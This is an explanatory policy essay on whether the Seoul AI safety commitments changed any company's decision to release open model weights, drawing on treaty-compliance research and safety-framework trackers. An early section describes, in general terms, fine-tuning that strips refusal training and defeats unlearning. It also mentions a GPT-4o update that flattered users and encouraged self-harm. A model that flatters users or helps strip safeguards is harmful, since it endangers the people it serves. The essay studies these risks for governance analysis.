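# Did the Seoul AI safety commitments change any decision to release model weights?

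## What the companies signed and how it could affect a weight release

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about the severe risks of advanced AI. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and named sixteen companies that had agreed to them. Four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to set limits in advance on the risk it would accept from its most capable models, to publish a document explaining those limits, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks within them.

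Some of these companies also publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download a model and run it without the company's involvement. A weight release is permanent, so a promise not to deploy dangerous models seems to matter most for these releases. It is less clear whether the promise has ever led a company to withhold, delay or modify a release it would otherwise have made. That depends on what the text requires and on several steps between signing and releasing, any of which can fail.

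### Why a weight release is different

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as "open-weight" when its weights are freely available for download. An open-weight model can be small enough to run on a single computer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the company's two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

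Most developers of such models don't release the training data or training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although people often call the models "open source". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.

The alternative to releasing weights is hosted access, in which the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that when something goes wrong, a host can update its safety filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke their access, or shut the whole system down.

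A developer can't enforce any of these measures after releasing a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A filter is a separate program that screens requests and answers, and someone running the model on their own computer can leave it out. Monitoring and account bans need a central point through which all requests pass, which downloaded copies don't have. The developer also can't take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI wrote in the model card that attackers could modify the models "without the possibility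 for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

One safeguard does remain when the weights are released, which is the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. But fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can remove it, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. An attacker does not have to write the examples, because the model will generate them when prompted. Researchers have also used fine-tuning, on as few as ten unrelated examples, to defeat leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most people would never attempt this, but a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and post the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

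Leaving hazardous material out of the training data seems to hold up better, since fine-tuning cannot easily reactivate something the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

Residual risk, the risk left over after safeguards, therefore depends on how a company releases a model as well as on what the model can do. A developer has to specify the form of release before it can say whether a model is safe to deploy. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted model. They do not conclude that open release is generally a mistake. Some safety research requires direct access to weights, hospitals and governments can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and a model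 that only matches what is already available elsewhere adds little risk.

### What the text requires

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered commitments and no separate rule for open weights, but several clauses are relevant to a weight release.

Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They should consider the deployment context and how well their mitigations work against "foreseeable use and misuse". On a natural reading, this covers open-weight releases. It is highly foreseeable that someone will remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning, so an assessment that assumed the safeguards would stay in place would fall short.

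Under Commitment II, each company agreed to set its own thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it arrived at them and, where appropriate, seek input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. A note at the end allows companies to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment. A company could therefore set a stricter threshold for models whose weights it intends to publish, but it is not required to. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues observed that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

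Under commitment III, companies must then explain how their mitigations will keep risk within the thresholds. One example it gives is "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". In the preamble, companies also promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" through cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. The word "unreleased" suggests that the drafters knew some signatories publish weights and saw no point in asking them to secure weights that are already public. Signatories promise to protect unreleased weights from theft, but the text contains no test for when they may release them.

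The Seoul commitments could change a weight release mainly through commitment IV. Signatories agree to set out a process for models that reach a risk threshold, and to continue developing and deploying such a model only if they judge that its residual risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Residual risk is usually higher for open weights, so this clause could in principle bar a company from releasing a model's weights but still allow it to offer the model through its own servers. However, the company itself writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the residual risk is low enough.

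In the remaining commitments, the companies promised to keep improving their methods (V), to stick to the earlier commitments and assign staff and resources to them (VI), to be publicly transparent about implementation (VII), and to explain what part outsiders play, if any (VIII). They also promised to publish all of this in a document called a safety framework by the February 2025 AI summit in Paris.

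A company could argue that the commitments don't cover a weight release because of how two terms are handled. The text never defines "deploy". Publishing weights is deployment in any ordinary sense, but a company could claim otherwise without contradicting the text. The definition of "frontier AI" is a more serious problem. The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On a strict reading, a signatory could say that its open-weight model is not quite at the frontier, so the commitments don't apply to it. Four months is a short time, though, and a model that far behind the leaders can still be dangerous.

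The commitments are voluntary. They set no penalties and give no outside body the job of checking compliance. Companies may also change their approach later, as long as they explain the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's launch press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said that regulation would have to accompany it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that companies may keep information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or disclose too much commercially sensitive information. A signatory could therefore hold back a model on safety grounds without ever saying so and still comply with the text.

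Law and later pledges now partly overlap with the Seoul commitments. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In September 2026, six of the Seoul signatories joined a further self-regulatory pledge at the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A cautious release decision in 2026 may therefore be due more to the law or the White House pledge than to the Seoul commitments.

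### Who signed

The sixteen original signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added four companies to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The table sorts all twenty companies by what they had done with their general-purpose models up to early December 2026, with an asterisk marking the four that joined later.

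| Usually releases weights | Sometimes does | Never does |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Amazon | Anthropic |
| G42 | Google | Inflection AI |
| IBM | Microsoft | Magic* |
| Meta | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| MiniMax* | OpenAI | |
| Mistral AI | xAI | |
| Nvidia* | | |
| Technology Innovation Institute | | |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | | |
| 01.AI* | | |

Some companies are easier to place than others. Amazon (2026) compared its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, with open-weight models from Zhipu, Mistral, Meta and Nvidia and closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) includes models from Google and MiniMax, and MLex describes 01.AI as a specialist in open-source models. IBM's Granite, G42's Jais and Cohere's Command R are well-known open-weight families, although Cohere restricts commercial use. Microsoft, Naver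 and xAI have each published some models and kept others closed. Meta belongs in the left-hand column because of its longer record, although it departed from that practice in 2026. The right-hand column is the least certain because it is based on the absence of any well-known release, not on a stated policy against releasing weights.

Signing could hardly have changed a weight release by the four companies on the right, since there is no sign that they were planning any. It could have affected releases by the other sixteen, but at least two of them did not regard the pledge as a promise to stop releasing weights. In the UK government's press release, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, praised the company's newly released Llama 3 and the value of "democratizing access", while Najwa Aaraj, head of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, said her institute was committed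 to open-sourcing its language models.

Three signatories had a safety framework before they signed. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed such policies that year. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. Under the commitments, only companies without a framework were to produce one. Signing cannot have caused Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, though it may have influenced later revisions. The summit's effect on Google DeepMind's framework is less clear, because the company might have timed its framework to the summit.

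### From a signature to a release decision

If the Seoul commitments changed a weight release, they most likely did so by leading a company that signed them to write a framework. The framework contains a threshold, the company tests a new model against it, and the result determines whether and how the company releases the model. The published frameworks are meant to work roughly this way. METR finds that most of them define dangerous capabilities, prescribe tests for them and state conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's framework, for example, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

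Suppose Larkspur, an invented company that normally publishes its weights, signs the commitments in May 2024. Early in 2025 it publishes a framework under which it will not release a model that gives someone with basic training in biology real help in producing a known pathogen, unless safeguards bring the risk back down. In 2026 Larkspur's testers fine-tune a new model to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, and find that it gives this kind of help. Filters would block such requests on Larkspur's servers, but anyone running the model elsewhere could remove them. Larkspur cancels the weight release and offers hosted access instead. Signing changed the decision, because without the pledge Larkspur would have had no framework, run no such test, and released the weights.

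If Larkspur signs but never writes a framework, the commitments don't explain what it later does with its weights. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six real signatories in that position. The commitments also don't explain Larkspur's decisions if it already had a framework in 2023 and didn't change it after Seoul.

A framework can also lack a usable threshold. Larkspur might describe its review committees and principles without naming any result that would stop a release. Such vagueness is common enough that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) judged it difficult to predict companies' decisions from their frameworks or to determine whether they had kept their commitments. A threshold might instead be precise but written for a hosted service, so that it relies on filters that downloaded copies of the model will not have.

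Even if Larkspur sets a good threshold, its test may miss the danger. If staff test the model exactly as it will be released, it refuses to answer and they record a low risk, but a stranger who fine-tuned it on some harmful examples would get a very different result. Larkspur may also decide that its model needs no test because it is a few months behind the leaders and so does not count as frontier AI.

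Finally, a clear test result does not force a decision. Larkspur's managers could raise the threshold and publish their reasons, which the commitments allow. They could argue that the marginal risk is small because a competitor has already released something just as capable. They could also release the weights anyway, since nobody can penalise them under the commitments.

The hardest break to see from outside occurs when Larkspur does keep its weights private. Its tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, and the company cites its framework when it announces that the model will be available only through hosted access. But three months earlier, the board had decided for commercial reasons to stop giving away its best models. The documents are all consistent with Larkspur following its framework, but it would have kept the weights private even if it had never signed.

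## What would count as evidence that signing changed a decision

Signing changed a decision to release weights if the same company, with the same model, would have acted differently had it never signed. It would have published weights that it kept private, published them sooner, or left out a modification that it made. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, applies the same test to treaties: if a treaty constrains its members, a member would have complied less had it stayed out. Nobody can observe what a company that signed would have done without signing, so all the evidence is indirect, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

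### The framework and the signature

When a company withholds weights and cites its safety framework, showing that the Seoul commitments changed the decision takes more evidence than showing that the framework did. The framework must have changed the decision, and the company must also have written the framework, or made the relevant part as strict as it is, because it had signed the commitments.

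Some companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, already had frameworks in 2023. For them, signing would matter only if it led them to tighten a threshold or keep a framework they would otherwise have dropped. In a competitive industry, a company could plausibly keep its framework because of a public promise, but this would be almost impossible to detect because outsiders would see only that the framework hadn't changed.

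The extra step also lowers the probability. If the evidence makes it 50% likely that a framework changed a release and, if so, 30% likely that the company would have had no such framework without Seoul, the chance that signing changed the release by this route is 15%.

### Why a good compliance record proves little

The simplest check is whether signatories kept their promises. By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states mostly obey the treaties they join, with little need for punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted this finding but argued that states comply because most treaties require only a modest change from what they would have done anyway.

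They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals did any harm. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where schools have cut rehearsals by 75%, and at fifteen in a district that cut none. The counts are about equal, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

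Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By that measure, several famous treaties look shallow. The interim SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and SALT II left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. States had made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol. Arsenals did shrink a lot under the arms treaties from around the end of the Cold War, with little enforcement, but Downs and colleagues question how much of this the treaties caused, since the Soviet system that had been building the weapons was disappearing.

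In a model of a trade agreement between two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, two rounds of retaliation against a country that cheats are enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The Seoul commitments carry no punishment and let each company write its own limits, so on this reasoning they should produce excellent compliance and little change. A company that sets its threshold well above anything it expects to build can keep its promise for years without changing any of its releases.

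To estimate an agreement's depth, Downs and colleagues suggest comparing what it requires with what states were doing when they signed it, or with the trend before then. For a weight release, that means looking at what the company was publishing before May 2024 and how its policy was already changing.

Von Stein tested the problem on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a state promises not to restrict current payments to other countries, such as payments for imports. The IMF does not directly reward states for signing or punish them for staying out. Her data cover up to 133 member states from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, signatories restricted payments in about 26% of annual observations and non-signatories in 76%. But the states that signed had changed their behaviour before they did so. About four years before signing, the share of them with restrictions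 fell from 70% to 31%, and the IMF generally urged states to sign only once they had lifted most or all of their restrictions.

Von Stein then built a statistical model in which unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, could affect both the choice to sign and the later behaviour. This selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the treaty effect estimated with a standard model. Signatories were still 13% less likely to impose restrictions in the first year after lifting them, but the effect virtually disappeared after that. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, picking out states that were going to avoid restrictions anyway.

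*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to her article, disputes the statistical method and also argues that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out a real effect. That argument seems right, and it applies to Seoul. Some companies signed because they were already cautious, and signing may still have made them more cautious.

Selection can also run the other way. In 1989, five years after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created a mandatory code for its members called Responsible Care. Its design resembled that of the Seoul commitments. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, nobody outside had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation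 Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected for its size and line of business.

Dirtier companies were more likely to take part. Participants then improved no faster than other companies. In some models they improved more slowly, though the gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to shield themselves from scrutiny, but they also point out that participants may have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies did.

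Later research has not settled the matter. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied Responsible Care again in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants and a method designed to correct for companies' choice to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) place both studies among those concluding that voluntary programmes are counter-productive at worst, but also cite others that found such programmes quite effective.

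King and Lenox also found that emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and that after Responsible Care began, the decline sped up mainly among companies outside it. They suggest one possible reason is that the code drew public attention to those companies. If an agreement can also change the behaviour of companies that never joined, then finding no difference between signatories and other companies does not prove that the agreement had no effect.

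Von Stein had 3,100 annual observations, and King and Lenox had more than 12,000 company-level observations. The Seoul commitments have twenty signatories, only some of which publish weights, and there are only a handful of releases that signing might have changed. No statistical correction works on so few cases. The evidence has to come from how companies made each decision, and it has to distinguish the effect of signing from everything else that could have led a company to the same choice.

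### What else could explain a withheld release

When a company withholds weights, commercial strategy is the hardest alternative explanation to distinguish from safety. Publishing weights gives competitors the product of an expensive training run and lets customers run the model without paying its developer. A company that is behind may publish anyway to win users, then stop once it has a model worth selling. Its best models are also likely to be its most dangerous, so it would be expected to keep its best model private under either explanation. But a company with a commercial motive would be expected to withhold strong models even when they test as safe, while one following a safety threshold would be expected to publish those that pass, and might remove the dangerous capability from a model that failed and then publish it.

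A company may also hold back a model because it performs poorly, and may prefer to attribute the delay to further safety testing. Poor performance is an unlikely explanation if the company launches the same model as a hosted service on schedule and withholds only the weights, but it remains plausible if the company releases nothing.

Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had already agreed in 2023 to test their models before release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, and Cohere, IBM and Nvidia were among eight companies that joined them in September. They promised internal and external testing, including for biological and cyber risks. The Seoul commitments added the threshold and the promise not to deploy a model above it. If one of these ten companies delays a release to run more tests, the 2023 promise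 explains the delay about as well as the Seoul commitments do. The Seoul commitments better explain a refusal to publish a model that has crossed a threshold.

California's safety-framework law, Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls it "relatively light touch transparency legislation", and it does not ban any release. But it legally requires much of what the signatories had promised voluntarily.

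Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, even if they publish the weights. A code of practice finished in July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, define levels of unacceptable risk and hold back any model that reaches them. These commitments are very close to what the Seoul signatories had promised.

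These laws affect what a company would have done if it had not signed, which is the comparison the question depends on. Larkspur, the invented company, wrote a framework after signing, tested its model and cancelled a weight release. If this happened in March 2025, signing changed the decision, because without signing Larkspur would have had no framework and would have published the weights. If it happened in March 2026, Larkspur might have written much the same framework without signing, because the law required one. It would then have run the same test and made the same decision, so signing would not have changed the decision, even if Larkspur's announcement mentioned Seoul.

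The clearest period for finding an effect is the roughly six months between February 2025, the deadline for companies to publish their frameworks, and that August, when similar legal duties began in Europe. Later decisions are harder to credit to Seoul, but not impossible. The main duties in California's Senate Bill 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and several signatories are smaller than that. The law also lets companies choose their own thresholds, so Seoul might explain why a particular threshold is strict even if the company has a framework because of the law.

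The Seoul commitments may also have influenced the laws, since legislators had published frameworks to draw on. That would be an important effect, but the laws apply equally to companies that never signed, so that influence would not show that a company's own signature changed what it released.

### How to test a single decision

Political scientists who study individual cases use a method called process tracing. They work out what evidence each explanation would have left behind if it were true, then look for it. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts evidence by how much finding it strengthens an explanation and how much not finding it weakens that explanation.

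The claim that signing changed a weight release must meet several necessary conditions, sometimes called "hoop" tests. The company must have signed before it made the decision. It must have intended to publish the weights, or there was nothing to change. If signing had its effect through a framework, the rule that stopped the release must be newer or stricter than anything the company had before May 2024, unless the company would have abandoned its earlier rule had it not signed. Someone must also have compared the model with that rule before the decision, because a comparison made afterwards can only justify it. Failing any of these conditions all but rules out the claim. A company with purely commercial motives could also meet them all, so meeting them proves little.

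A "smoking gun" is evidence that would nearly prove the claim if found, but whose absence hardly weakens it. One example would be a memo from the week of Larkspur's decision, recording that the weights were ready to publish and that the only obstacle was the biology threshold the company had adopted for Seoul. Failing to find such a memo would mean little, because companies rarely publish their internal deliberations. Minutes in which the sales team pressed for the release and the safety committee overruled it, citing the same threshold, would be better still. They would both support the claim and rule out the main rival explanation, that Larkspur withheld the weights for commercial reasons. Collier calls such evidence "doubly decisive".

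Most public evidence is what Collier calls "straw in the wind". A blog post that mentions safety, or a framework published shortly before a company becomes more cautious, makes the claim a little more likely but doesn't rule out other explanations. He warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the value of a piece of evidence depends on what else the researcher knows. A two-week delay is weak evidence at a company that often misses its dates and somewhat stronger evidence at one that never does.

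In a 2019 addendum he also accepts that rival explanations can be true together. Larkspur's board might withhold the weights both because the model failed a test and because it would earn more as a hosted service. Signing changed the decision only if the board would have published the weights without it. If the commercial reason was sufficient by itself, the board would have withheld them anyway, even if the directors sincerely cared about the threshold.

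For weight releases, the evidence ranks roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. An internal record from the time of the decision names the threshold as the reason, and other documents show that the company adopted that threshold because of Seoul.
2. Several people who took part in the decision independently give the same account, preferably under oath or against their own interest.
3. The company publishes a test result above its threshold and then withholds only the weights, while the hosted version goes ahead.
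4. The company names its framework or the Seoul commitments as the reason but publishes no test result.
5. The company refers to safety in general terms.
6. The company signs, or publishes a framework, and later releases fewer weights.

An internal record that mentions the threshold without its origin is excellent evidence that the framework changed the release, but incomplete evidence that signing the Seoul commitments did.

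### How much a company's statement is worth

Internal records seldom become public, so much of the argument will depend on what companies say. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives an idea of how much weight to put on their statements. The figures below are assumptions to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that signing changed a company's decision to withhold a particular release. Suppose also that a company would publicly credit its safety commitments 60% of the time if signing had changed the decision, and 20% of the time if it hadn't, since safety is a respectable reason to give for a commercial decision. Out of 1,000 such decisions, signing would have changed 50, and companies would credit their commitments in 30 of those. They would also do so in 190 of the other 950. Signing would therefore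 have changed the decision in 30 of the 220 cases with a public statement, so hearing the statement raises the observer's estimate from 5% to about 14%.

The statement nearly triples the probability from its starting point of 5%, but the claim remains unlikely. If the starting probability were 20%, the statement would raise it to 43%, still less than even. If an executive then repeats in an interview what the company has already said in a blog post, the interview adds very little evidence, because the same press strategy probably produced both.

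The 60% and 20% figures matter more than the starting point. If companies with a commercial motive were just as likely to cite safety as companies with a genuine safety reason, the statement should not change an observer's estimate, and if they were more likely to cite it, the statement should lower the estimate.

An internal memo saying that signing changed a decision would be strong evidence, because a company has little reason to write a false one. If researchers would find such a memo in 10% of the cases where signing mattered and 0.1% of the cases where it didn't, finding one would raise the probability that signing mattered from 5% to 84%. Searching and finding nothing would lower it only to about 4.5%.

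### Decisions that never become public

A company that withholds weights doesn't have to tell anyone, and it may never have announced the model. Suppose each decision to withhold weights has a 20% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. If signing led to three such decisions, the chance that none became public would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

An empty public record is thus weak evidence that nothing happened. Silence is certain if no releases were withheld and about 51% likely if three were, so it should roughly halve the odds of three hidden cases against none. The calculation also assumes that disclosures are independent. If one company that never discusses such matters made all three decisions, the chance of complete silence could be as high as 80%. But a company that has announced a release date can hardly hide a delay, so postponements of promised models are much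 more likely to be on the record than quiet cancellations.

A reasonable objection to the 20% figure is that companies like to publicise their caution. Anthropic did so on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed several delays at once in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Press accounts differ about what the company had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. A TechCrunch report quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) instead describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the pre-training of the next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The TechCrunch account fits better with *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in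 new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and with what the company had told reporters the week before.

The pause in releases seems to have been a separate decision. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei had defended the company's record in October by saying that it held back its Mythos model for four months.

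Anthropic therefore does disclose safety delays, and at some length, but it had unusually good reasons to. Amodei argued in the essay for laws that would slow AI development, and his argument was more credible because his company had already slowed itself down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, at a time when the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates. A company that has built its reputation on open models would have less to gain from announcing that its newest model was too dangerous to share.

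The delay is also poor evidence about the effect of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its models, and its safety framework is older than the summit. In the quoted passage, Amodei measures the classifiers against the company's own standard, what "we believe more capable models require". A developer of open weights also couldn't solve the problem the way Anthropic planned to, because people can run downloaded copies without the classifiers.

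Even at Anthropic, much of the deliberation became public only through leaks. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published six days before the essay, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe debates inside both companies over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public. Leaks like these suggest that, for the most closely watched companies, 20% is too low an estimate of the chance that a withheld release becomes public. At 50%, the chance that three withheld releases would all stay hidden falls to about 13%, so a lack of reports starts to count as evidence that there were none. For a signatory that few journalists cover and that had never announced the model, 20% may be too high.

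## What outside trackers record and what they leave out

Companies rarely explain why they held back a model, so outside groups that monitor them are an obvious source of evidence. METR, the Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all follow the Seoul signatories closely. None of their findings include a weight release that a signatory withheld, delayed or altered. This is only weak evidence that signing had no effect, because the trackers mostly assess documents and don't look for release decisions. They are more useful for showing which companies had a threshold that could have stopped a release.

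### Who published a framework

METR keeps an index of published frameworks and compares them in its "Common Elements" report. It records which of nine elements each framework contains, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment, and quotes the relevant passages, but does not grade the frameworks. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. The March 2025 and December 2025 editions each covered twelve, and the December edition was still online in November 2026.

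The table shows when each signatory first published a framework. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

| Signatory | First framework | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Published before signing |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Published before signing |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Published four days before signing |
| Magic | 2024 | Published before it signed in February 2025 |
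| Naver | 2024 | Published |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | Published in the month of the deadline |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | On time or a few weeks late |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Draft only |
| IBM, Samsung Electronics | Related documents by December 2025 | Borderline: METR does not count them |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | Not published |

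Seven companies published a framework or a draft within weeks of the deadline. This is the best evidence in the trackers that signing had any effect. No law required a framework at the time. Some companies may have been preparing for the European rules due that August, but that wouldn't explain why so many frameworks appeared at about the same time. Signing probably led these seven to produce a framework, or at least to produce it sooner. No company has joined METR's list since.

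IBM and Samsung are hard to classify. METR mentions in a footnote that both published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments, but leaves them out of its twelve without explaining why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, lists twelve companies that kept their promise to publish and six that did not, and IBM and Samsung are on neither list. The omission matters more for IBM, because it usually releases weights and Samsung isn't known to. Neither METR nor SaferAI has assessed whether IBM's document contains a threshold that could stop a release.

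A company could also publish a framework and still fall short of what it had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results on 19 February 2025. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. Even the better documents, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague risk thresholds.

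*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, breaks down the same results. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. METR's twelve companies include ten of the original sixteen signatories, the same number that had fully or partly met the commitments. If these are the same ten companies, the Midas Project put IBM and Samsung among those that fell short.

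Two of the companies without a framework, Mistral and Zhipu, still hadn't published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The open-weight framework that Zhipu produced with Concordia AI in November recommends practices to developers in general and doesn't set limits for Zhipu's own releases.

A company may also have a framework that it hasn't published. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As quoted by METR, the code requires companies to show their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risk. Regulators may therefore have a Mistral framework that no tracker has seen. But a framework written to comply with the code would show the effect of European law rather than of the Seoul commitments.

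### What the frameworks commit companies to

A framework can only stop a release if it sets some kind of limit. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Naver's framework has conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds, and Magic's has the reverse. Cohere's and Nvidia's have neither, although Nvidia's has conditions for halting development.

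METR's checklist shows that a framework contains a halting condition, but not how firm that condition is. SaferAI tried to measure this by scoring each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

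One of these criteria is whether the company has a clear policy of stopping if its safeguards prove inadequate, which bears directly on whether its framework could stop a release. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest on it, at 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. Even xAI's policy says only that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risks serious and unjustifiable. METR counts nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but none has a commitment to stop that is firm and complete by SaferAI's standards.

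The companies also give few numbers. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. Even with a company's full test results, outsiders often couldn't tell whether those results should have stopped a release.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still score only 54%. SaferAI assessed whether a framework describes a threshold, not whether the threshold is sensible, so a company could do well on that criterion with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether it was too generous.

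The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' conduct more widely. Its index rates nine companies on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability testing to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven experts grade the companies using public evidence and a survey, which five of the nine answered for the July 2026 edition. The institute then averages the grades on a scale up to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

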